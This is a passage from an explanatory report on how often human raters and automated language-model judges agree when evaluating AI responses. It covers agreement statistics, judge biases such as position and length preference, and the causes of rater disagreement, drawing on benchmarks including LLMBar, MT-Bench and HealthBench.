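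Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, describe GDPval's tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained. GDPval's 70.8% agreement rate is therefore probably a better guide to how often people agree about a careful brief than about a one-line message like the tenant's.

### Asking whether one response passes

Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, asked raters directly whether a response followed its instruction. Their data set, riSum, has 300 instructions about 100 short documents, including emails, news stories and reviews. Three models answered each instruction, and at least three of 14 annotators judged each of the 900 answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question. When the same annotators graded the same answers from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the instruction,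 alpha was 0.11.

An alpha of 0.54 can't be compared directly with the percentages above because it is a different measure. The annotators said yes to about 87% of the answers. Together, that rate and the alpha imply that two annotators gave the same yes-or-no verdict about 89% of the time.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts that ask for marketing emails, memos and similar texts, each with up to 20 constraints. Programs check constraints such as sentence length, and GPT-4o-mini judges nine others, such as whether the tone is consistent and the claims are supported. To test this judge, two experts each gave a yes-or-no verdict on one constraint for each of 250 responses. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.94, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83.

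Purpura and colleagues call these "agreement scores" and don't name the statistic, so the scores are hard to interpret. If 0.94 is percent agreement, the experts disagreed on 15 of the 250 responses, but if it is a kappa and nearly all the responses passed, they disagreed on one or two.

The experts may well have passed nearly all of the responses. Across the whole benchmark, the judge passed about 95% of responses on these nine constraints, partly because its prompt defines a score of 5 out of 10 as neutral, and a 5 counts as a pass. If the experts were as lenient, two of them passing 95% of responses at random would agree about 90% of the time, and 94% agreement would be a kappa of only about 0.4. The 82% agreement between the judge and an expert would also be worse than chance, unless the expert failed many more responses than the judge did.

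The last of these studies, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), used both kinds of verdict. It collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and gave the same briefs to AI agents. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a reasonable client would accept it. When evaluators instead judged which of two agents had done better on a project, they agreed 56.9% of the time.

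| Form of verdict | Study | Who judged | Agreement | Statistic and treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired labelers | 72% | Percent agreement on a two-way choice |
| Comparison | Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors; a separate unscreened group | 72.6%; 77.3% | Percent agreement; treatment of ties not given with the figures |
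| Comparison | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 58 raters, mostly graduate students | 63%; 81% | Percent agreement with ties as a third verdict; with ties left out |
| Comparison | Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the relevant occupation, three per deliverable | 70.8% | Average score, with half credit for a tie against a preference |
| Comparison | Mazeika and colleagues | Trained workers and subject experts, three per pair | 56.9% | Percent agreement with ties as a third verdict |
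| Yes or no | Skopek and colleagues | 14 annotators, at least three per answer | 0.54 (about 89% of verdicts match) | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Yes or no | Purpura and colleagues | Two experts | 0.94 | Not named |
| Yes or no | Mazeika and colleagues | Trained workers and subject experts, three per deliverable | 94.4% | Percent agreement |

### Why yes-or-no verdicts agree more often

One reason is that yes-or-no verdicts are lopsided, so raters agree more often by chance. When raters compare two responses in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so the unscreened contractors' 77.3% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.55. The riSum annotators' 89% is equivalent to 0.54. The two groups therefore agreed about equally well relative to chance, even though their raw agreement differed by about 12 points.

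The 94.4% in the Remote Labor Index needs even more correction for chance agreement. No agent passed more than 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time. Individual evaluators must have passed somewhat more than that, because two fails outvoted a lone pass. If 94.4% is the share of pairs of evaluators who matched, then evaluators split two to one on about 8.4% of deliverables. A majority accepted fewer than 2% on average. So for every deliverable that the majority accepted, there were about four or five that only one of the three evaluators accepted. Kappa would be roughly 0.15 to 0.35. Mazeika and colleagues sensibly checked every pass again themselves.

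The imbalance has since shrunk. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. At a 16% pass rate, chance agreement is only about 73%. In July 2026, the leaderboard page of Scale Labs, which helped to develop the index, still listed an agreement rate of 94.4%. That figure dates from when evaluators rejected nearly everything, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

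A yes-or-no question can also be narrower than a comparison. A rater choosing between two letters to a landlord may have to weigh a warm tone against a clear demand, and sensible people can weigh them differently. Checking whether a letter names a repair date requires no such judgment. But the yes-or-no question "Would a reasonable client accept this?" covers everything about the work, so narrowness can't explain the evaluators' 94.4%.

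Finally, whoever chooses the criteria settles some disagreements before any rater starts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business school cases reviewed ten sets of questions, answers and grades. They all accepted the questions and model solutions, and they agreed 90% of the time on whether the automated grading was acceptable. But when they graded the answers themselves, only 46.7% of their pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The gaps were wider when they had written rubrics with different levels of detail or set different thresholds for partial credit. A shared rubric would have removed much of that disagreement from the scores without changing anyone's mind about what a good answer was.

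Mazeika and colleagues tried using rubrics for each project but dropped them because an agent's work, especially in design, could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. Raters could all agree that the work met the rubric even though the client would send it back.

### Which figures can be compared

The treatment of ties can change an agreement rate by almost 20 points. MT-Bench's 63% and 81% come from the same raters judging the same answers. Under GDPval's rule, which gives half credit when only one of two raters calls a tie, MT-Bench's rate would be about 75%, judging by the numbers of votes behind its two figures. The Remote Labor Index's 56.9% would also become about 75%, because 37.2% of its pairs of verdicts had one tie and only 5.9% were directly opposed. GDPval's own rate is 70.8%, which is the highest of the three published rates (leaving out MT-Bench's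 81%) but the lowest when all three studies use the same rule.

Even that ranking doesn't show that GDPval's professionals were worse judges, because they might have compared deliverables that were closer in quality. In the summary study, with the same researchers judging, agreement varied between 65% and 80% depending only on which pairs they compared.

Chance-corrected figures aren't interchangeable either. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, had two annotators grade samples of training data in five languages, and report agreement of at least 0.87 for every data set and language. They used AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered grades, to avoid the kappa paradox. Scoring riSum's yes-or-no verdicts with AC1 would raise their agreement from 0.54 to 0.86. Most of the difference between 0.87 and 0.54 could therefore come from the formula rather than from how reliable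 the annotators were.

Agreement is safest to compare within a single study, where the raters and the material stay the same. The riSum annotators agreed much more on yes-or-no judgments than on grades from 1 to 5, even after correction for chance. This supports using yes-or-no verdicts, though higher agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Agreement of about 72% on comparisons could come from raters' mistakes or from pairs in which neither response is better. One test in the summary study helps separate these explanations. A single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched it 77% of the time.

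If every pair has a better summary, and each labeler and researcher independently picks it 83% of the time, two of them would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three labelers would match a researcher about 78% of the time. If instead people choose at random on 56% of the pairs and all agree on the rest, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three labelers would match a researcher no more often than that. The observed match with a researcher was 77%, close to the first prediction, so the labelers' disagreements were mostly not random choices between equally good summaries.

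This doesn't establish that the majority was right. The numbers would be the same if the choice were purely a matter of taste, with 83% of people preferring one summary in each pair and 17% preferring the other. The majority of three would then predict a fourth person's choice because that person would probably share the common taste.

People's judgments after hearing the other side are better evidence. When the researchers in the summary study discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many of the original disagreements were oversights. But colleagues on one project can also agree because discussion leads them to a shared convention, and strangers might not have agreed as often.

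In the MT-Bench study, raters who disagreed with GPT-4's choice were shown its judgment. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. So in about four in ten cases, a rater found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own choice.

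## Do automated judges agree with people?

On requests where human raters often disagree with each other, strong language models agree with the raters about as often as the raters agree among themselves. On requests with a clear right answer, the models rarely go wrong when one response is plainly worse, but they are less accurate than people when the worse response looks better than it is or breaks one of several requirements.

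### How a judge works and how researchers test it

The simplest prompt for an automated judge contains the instruction, two responses and an order to name the better one without explanation. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tried several additions:

- general rules, such as to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction"
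- criteria for this particular instruction, which the model writes beforehand
- the model's own answer to the instruction, as a reference
- a request to reason before choosing

Other judges grade a single response or check it against a list of criteria.

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's labels on the same sample of responses. The natural standard is how often the people agreed with each other, and both GDPval's grader and MOSAIC's judge fell short of it. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI, came close. Six annotators, working in pairs, decided whether each of 90 responses contained a given violation. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

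A judge can agree with people on most items while almost never finding fault. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people gave 122 of 130 items a "yes". GPT-5 agreed with them on 93.8% of the items but flagged only one of the other eight, so its kappa was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96.2% and flagged six of the eight, and its kappa was 0.69. These estimates are imprecise because people marked down only eight items.

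### Wrong answers that look right

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a test for automated judges. Each of its 419 items has an instruction, a response that follows it and one that doesn't. They took 100 of the pairs from existing collections of human preferences, and edited or dropped any pair in which neither response was objectively better.

The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning the wrong response tends to be more polished. For the largest group, the researchers looked for a second instruction similar to the first. They then paired a weak model's answer to the first instruction with a stronger answer to the second, so the wrong response was fluent but answered a different request. ChatGPT judged every candidate pair eight times, using four prompts with the responses in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of those verdicts were right.

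Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, illustrate the problem with a request for the most common word in a sentence where "from", "a" and "perspective" each appear twice. One response just lists those three words. The other, a tidy full sentence, answers "humans" and says it appears twice, though it appears only once.

On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt chose the right response 73.1% of the time. Adding rules to the prompt raised that to 80.8%, and adding self-written criteria and a reference answer as well raised it to 82.8%. Asking the model to reason first, on top of the rules, lowered accuracy to 76.6%, because the reasoning often favored the polished response even more. Judges built on ChatGPT did worse than chance, partly because of how the pairs were filtered.

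Two experts who had not helped build LLMBar agreed with each other on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 95%, while GPT-4 matched the answer key 82.8% of the time. The gap in accuracy between people and GPT-4 is probably wider than the gap between these figures, because the 95% measures agreement between two people rather than accuracy. If the experts' mistakes were independent, each was right about 97% of the time.

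Liu and colleagues tested judges on a much larger scale, crossing 25 open models with 15 prompting methods on four sets of human-labeled pairs (both parts of LLMBar, MT-Bench, and a set of summaries written to specific requests). They also ran 38 open and proprietary models with one simple prompt. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 97.5% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs and 84.5% of its adversarial ones, while OpenAI's o1-mini matched them on 88.6% of the adversarial pairs. Wen, Niu and colleagues describe LLMBar as close to saturated in *IF-RewardBench* (2026).

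Elaborate prompts often didn't help. Three popular benchmarks use prompts that give the judge a detailed plan for evaluating a response. With GPT-4o as the judge, those prompts averaged between 81.1% and 83.0% over the four sets, and the simple prompt averaged 85.7%. On MT-Bench, though, all three beat the simple prompt by more than three points. One likely reason is that MT-Bench's raters judged general quality, which the longer prompts describe, while LLMBar's labels depend only on whether the response followed the instruction.

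The best prompting method also depends on the model. Having the judge analyze each response separately before comparing them gave the highest average across the 25 models, but this method ranked seventh when Liu and colleagues paired each method with the model that suited it best.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models against 20 sets of human judgments and concluded that models can be reliable evaluators of instruction following. The evidence for that conclusion is narrow because it comes from LLMBar, where GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary pairs and 0.58 on adversarial ones. With chance agreement of about 50%, GPT-4o was right about 92% of the time on ordinary pairs and 79% on adversarial ones.

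Elsewhere the results varied widely. GPT-4o's average kappa over all yes-or-no and category judgments was 0.28, and on one set of safety ratings it was −0.24, worse than chance. People were also inconsistent on that set, where a single rater's kappa with the pooled human verdict was only 0.27. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge on each new task before relying on it.

### Checking one requirement at a time

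Automated judges do very well at catching deliberate violations of a clear requirement. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected constraints from real chatbot conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and paired 500 of them with 500 tasks. For each pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. Four judges, not told which was which, were right 91.5% to 94.9% of the time. They caught over 98% of the violations but wrongly failed 9% to 15% of the answers meant to comply.

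Some of the fails counted as wrong may have been correct, because the answer key was based on what the model had been told to do, and a model that tries to avoid pronouns sometimes uses one. The researchers inspected only a subset by hand.

The choice of constraints also favored the judges. Canaverde and colleagues wanted objective constraints, so they kept only those on which three models gave the same verdict for at least 70% of the tasks they tried. This removed requests like "Write a creative response". Those three models were also three of the four judges in the test, so the 95% was measured on constraints that the models already tended to judge the same way.

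Accidental violations are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues assembled 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 requirements each. Students decided whether each response met each requirement, unless a script existed to check it. The researchers then tested 22 automated judges and a new group of people against these labels.

Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge, had an F1 score of 0.68 for finding violations, compared with 0.74 for the people. F1 combines the share of real violations that a judge catches with the share of its reported violations that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The strong open models scored about 0.5. Judges did best on numbers and formatting, and trailed people most on style and on requirements that depend on social context.

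The same study had judges rank up to eight responses to each instruction. Gemini-3-Pro's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the correct one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means an unrelated order. People reached 0.755. Judges did better when they checked the requirements one by one than when they compared whole responses, probably because comparing whole responses requires them to find the requirements first. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.572 when checking requirements and 0.513 when comparing whole responses.

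Stronger judges have come out since, but the responses have improved too, and Wen and colleagues found that judging gets harder as the models writing them get better.

Length is another obstacle when automated judges evaluate an AI agent's work rather than a text. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labeled each of 200 runs by coding agents. Automated judges matched the majority label well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had used excessive resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracing every action through a long log.

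### When people disagree with each other

Automated judges seem most like people on data that people disagree about. For *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four annotators compared each of 1,752 pairs of responses to 438 instructions, which ranged from brainstorming to questions about numerical data. The researchers left out each annotator in turn and measured how often that person matched the majority of the other three, and how often a judge did. People matched the majority 67.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B matched it 66.2% of the time.

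Lyu and colleagues then gave the judges a human-written answer to consult. GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose to 67.9%, just above the annotators' own figure. The smallest judge's agreement fell. Choosing the best method for each type of task raised overall agreement to 69.4%, but the researchers chose the methods and scored them on the same pairs, which inflates the result.

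An automated judge that follows common preferences will match the majority of raters more often than a typical rater does, so a higher agreement rate than people reach doesn't show that the judge understood the requests better.

The table compares the best judge in several tests with the human figure from the same data.

| Test | Treatment of disputed items | Best judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
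| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | Edited or dropped | 97.5% | 90% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Edited or dropped | 88.6% | 95% |
| MT-Bench pairs, in Liu and colleagues | Ties dropped | 84.0% | 81% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Kept | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| Wen and colleagues (Kendall correlation) | Kept only if two reviewers confirmed the order | 0.609 | 0.755 |

Automated judges score above the human figure on MT-Bench and HREF, which still contain disputed cases, and below it on the two harder sets, from which researchers removed disputed cases. LLMBar's ordinary pairs are both clear-cut and easy, and the 90% human agreement figure for them comes from only 20 pairs. The human figures for LLMBar and MT-Bench measure agreement between people, not accuracy, so they are only roughly comparable with the judges' scores.

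Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, show how much depends on human consensus. Their data set, UPHELD, is about conversation rather than instructions. Professional script writers wrote dialogues, AI models wrote alternative versions of single turns, and five annotators rated each alternative on whether it was reasonable and how closely it matched the original in content and style. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The researchers compared judges with the most common human label:

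| How many of the five annotators agreed | Yes-or-no judge | Judge grading from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

Some of the increase is due to easy items. The annotators agreed most about planted responses that were random replies or close paraphrases of the original, which any decent judge can recognize. The two-vote row is hard to interpret for the yes-or-no judge, because at least three of five people must agree on a yes-or-no question. The items in that row presumably come from the graded questions, which gave people more options than the judge had.

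Even so, a single accuracy figure for this judge would depend mostly on which items were included. A developer could raise it from about 80% to 93% just by discarding the items people disagreed on.

### A request with two readings

Automated judges and people sometimes disagree because they understood the request differently. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of pushing a model toward a topic while it responds to a general prompt such as "Tell a story". An automated judge, OLMo2-32B, graded the responses from 0 to 2 on three criteria, and the researchers graded about 1,200 of them by hand. Kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.779 for whether the topic was present, 0.620 for fluency, and only 0.456 for whether the response followed the prompt. The researchers' average kappa with each other was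 0.82 on a small shared sample.

In 176 cases, the researchers gave a 1 for following the prompt and the judge gave a 2. Most of these responses merely restated the prompt. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief" as a deep personal conviction, which the judge accepted but the researchers didn't.

Macocco and colleagues treat this as one specific mismatch, which accounts for nearly half of the disagreements on this criterion. If the 176 cases counted as matches, the judge would agree with the researchers on 84% of responses instead of 69%, about the same as its agreement on whether the topic was present. But the judge's task was to decide whether a response did what the prompt asked.

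The judge's reading isn't absurd, since "Explain a belief" can mean "explain what a belief is." The researchers had an advantage over most raters because they had written the prompts themselves and knew they wanted the model to pick a belief.

### Known biases

The easiest bias to detect is position bias, a preference for a response because of its place in the order. Researchers test for it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 picked the same response both times on 90.6% of LLMBar's pairs. Falcon-180B, an open model, did so on 12% when asked to reason first.

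Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite earlier research showing that judges also tend to favor longer responses, put fluent style ahead of factual accuracy, and give unusually high scores to text they wrote themselves.

A preference for longer responses can lower a judge's agreement with people, who don't always share it. In the HREF data, always choosing the shorter response matched people's choices 53.2% of the time, while always choosing the longer one matched them 43.1% of the time. On open questions such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", always choosing the shorter response matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, more often than any of the language-model judges did.

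A judge's preference for its own output is harder to establish. Lyu and colleagues found that judges strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones, but the model-written answers may have been better. LLMBar includes 47 pairs in which GPT-4 deliberately wrote the wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues worried that this would give GPT-4 an unfair advantage as a judge, but with the best prompt it was right on only 72.3% of those pairs, compared with 84% to 90% in the other adversarial groups. This is consistent with GPT-4 favoring its own writing, though the sample is small and those pairs may be harder.

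The grading scale also affects how closely models agree with people. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The overall intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale. Agreement also differed greatly between tasks. On the 0-to-5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for MT-Bench's open-ended questions.

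### The limits of validation

A judge's score against human labels depends on the labels as well as the judge. Suppose each response has a correct yes-or-no verdict and the human labels are right 85% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 85%, because it would disagree with the labels wherever they were wrong. A judge that is right only 75% of the time but makes every mistake the people make would score 90%. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may appear aligned simply because similar biases affect both.

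Researchers can improve the labels by taking the majority verdict of several raters, which removes independent mistakes but not shared ones. They can also drop the disputed items, as LLMBar's builders did, but then the test doesn't measure how the judge handles disputed requests. When a request allows several verdicts, the usual validation method can select the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the judge selected by common methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for more than one correct rating.

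A judge can be consistent and still often wrong, like the customer-service judge that nearly always repeated its verdicts. On LLMBar, having GPT-4 reconsider whenever the order of the responses changed its choice raised its consistency between orders from 91.8% to 97.5%, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 83.0%.

Agreement among several judges can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people graded AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did, but their grades didn't track the people's average. Wen and colleagues found that repeated votes from one model on the same question help only up to a point. GLM-4.6's ranking score rose from 0.422 with one vote to 0.484 with five, and stayed there with seven. People scored 0.755, so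 most of the gap came from the model's consistent errors, which extra votes wouldn't remove.

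## Why do raters disagree?

Researchers can't tell from an agreement rate whether raters made mistakes or the question had no settled answer, so they have looked for other evidence. The causes they describe fall into four groups, illustrated here with the tenant's request for a persuasive letter to her landlord.

| Cause | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's mistake | A rater fails the letter for not giving a repair date, having missed the date in the last line | Asking the same rater again, with the line pointed out |
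| Different tastes or standards | One rater thinks a firm tone persuades landlords, and another thinks it annoys them | Asking more raters, and finding that each side keeps its view from one letter to the next |
| An ambiguous request | One rater assumes that the tenant wants repairs, and another that she wants lower rent | Asking the tenant |
| A borderline response | The letter has to ask for something specific, and it asks for "some help with the heating soon" | Asking the same rater twice and finding that the verdict changes, or finding that a slightly clearer letter ends the split |

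A disagreement can have more than one cause. If the tenant never said what tone she wanted, a disagreement about tone comes from both the raters' different tastes and the gap in her request.

### Asking the same person again

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

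The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own labels. Without the labels that their own authors had rejected, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. So mistakes caused some of the disagreement, but people stood by most of what they had said. (Alpha started low partly because the researchers chose sentences that had divided earlier annotators.)

Even this test doesn't always identify a mistake. Annotators compared a text saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two colleagues read that annotator's explanation and accepted it.

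People also change their minds without hearing any reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). Because the requests were their own, they didn't have to guess what someone else meant.

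If each person had a fixed preference for each pair and sometimes chose against it by accident, 68% consistency would mean that they chose the response they preferred about 80% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would then agree on only 68% of pairs, not far below the 70% to 80% that different people usually reach. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that individuals' inconsistency could cause much of the disagreement in comparisons.

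In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students grade individual responses and also choose between pairs of the same responses. A student's choice matched the student's own grades 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third answer. Two different students choosing between the same pair agreed about as often, 59% of the time.

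Experts are inconsistent too, especially about borderline cases. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists interpreted the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their first diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia, in which the cells are abnormal but not cancerous.

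### Asking more people, or the requester

Raters who apply different standards disagree more consistently than raters who make random slips. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts graded AI responses, and the intraclass correlation for a single expert's grades was only 0.269. On whether responses kept proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, so the experts agreed less than chance would predict. When one expert gave a high grade, the others tended to give low ones. The researchers attributed this to the experts' different clinical frameworks. The same three experts would probably split the same way if they graded more responses.

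For grades, the size of a disagreement can also suggest its cause. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a label one level away from the reference as a boundary case, and a label two or more levels away as a misunderstanding of the concept.

Another test is whether different judges have trouble with the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that divided people. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the labeling instructions, though borderline texts would produce the same pattern. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no overlap between the items that divided their students and those that divided language models, but their models were small and may just have been poor judges.

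None of these tests can show what an ambiguous request meant, because only the requester knows that. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared outside labelers' ratings of search conversations with the users' own. In about a third of conversations, the user agreed with the minority of labelers. Satisfaction isn't the same as having a request fulfilled, and users may have disagreed with the majority for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Still, the majority opinion of outside labelers is an unreliable substitute for the requester's own judgment.

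### Physicians and HealthBench

The largest study of why raters disagree is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). HealthBench is a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, for which physicians judged whether AI responses met written criteria. The study analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one conversation, one response and one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77.0% of verdicts were passes, two physicians passing responses at random at that rate would have split on about 35%, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

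Borgohain and Mariathas modeled each verdict as an overall average, plus an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion, and a remainder:

$$y = \mu + u_{\text{physician}} + v_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so some were more lenient than others, but not by much. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because responses met some criteria far more often than others. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

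The 81.8% remainder includes variation that doesn't come from disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases, but their model has no term for the quality of the response. If two physicians both fail a bad response on a criterion that most responses meet, their agreement is also counted in the remainder.

The split rate allows a rough correction. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree, or about 0.11 here. That is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 59% for disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 points or so of the remainder come from differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

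Borgohain and Mariathas found that almost nothing they measured predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other.

Borderline responses seem to cause some of the disagreement, though the evidence is partly circular. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates (under 50%) and on 1.9% in the group with pass rates above 94%. But the pass rates and the splits come from the same verdicts, and a case that everyone passed can't be a split. A version of the analysis meant to reduce this problem explained 3.0% of the variation.

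The result on ambiguity is more informative. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already classified the user's prompt by the kind of uncertainty in it, using a separate group process.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine was uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when information was missing, while medical uncertainty made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a response was right to call the evidence mixed. But if a user asks about a dose without giving an age, one physician might assume the user means an adult and another might fail the response for not asking.

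Nobody compared versions of the same prompt with more and less context, so the ambiguous prompts may differ from the clear ones in other ways, including the criteria that physicians applied to them.

These categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, so a prompt's category is a poor guide to any single case. The figure is low even though the split rate doubled, because physicians still agreed on 72% of the ambiguous cases and split on some of the clear ones.

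The 3.4% also looks smaller than it is, because splits are hard to predict. Two interchangeable physicians judging a toss-up would split only half the time. In this subset they split on 19.2% of cases, so even a label that perfectly separated toss-ups from unanimous cases would explain only about 38% of the variation. Ambiguity, as measured here, still explains far less than that.

The data provide little evidence about the other causes. About 94% of cases had exactly two raters, so a split is usually one against one. No physician judged the same case twice, so a slip looks the same as a settled opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with themselves could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. This estimate is little more than a guess because it is based on the pathologists' 53% figure for atypia, a borderline diagnosis.

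### The causes of disputed preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied comparisons between responses rather than yes-or-no verdicts. They used two collections of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three annotators judged each pair of responses. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement.

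| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The percentages overlap because raters can disagree about a pair for more than one reason. One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself as a server and described its qualities, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings, and the person who typed the request could have said which one they meant.

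Length was a more common cause of disagreement. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Both answered the question, so the choice depends mostly on how much the reader wants to read.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators why they made their choices. An annotator who skimmed both answers and carelessly picked the more detailed one would look the same as one who likes detail. The samples were also small (100 pairs from each collection to develop the categories and 50 more to test them), and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

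### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Researchers usually resolve disagreement by taking a majority vote, discarding disputed items, or having raters discuss them until they agree. Kraus and Kroll (2025) point out in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that researchers who use any of these methods assume each item has one true label, which disagreement obscures.

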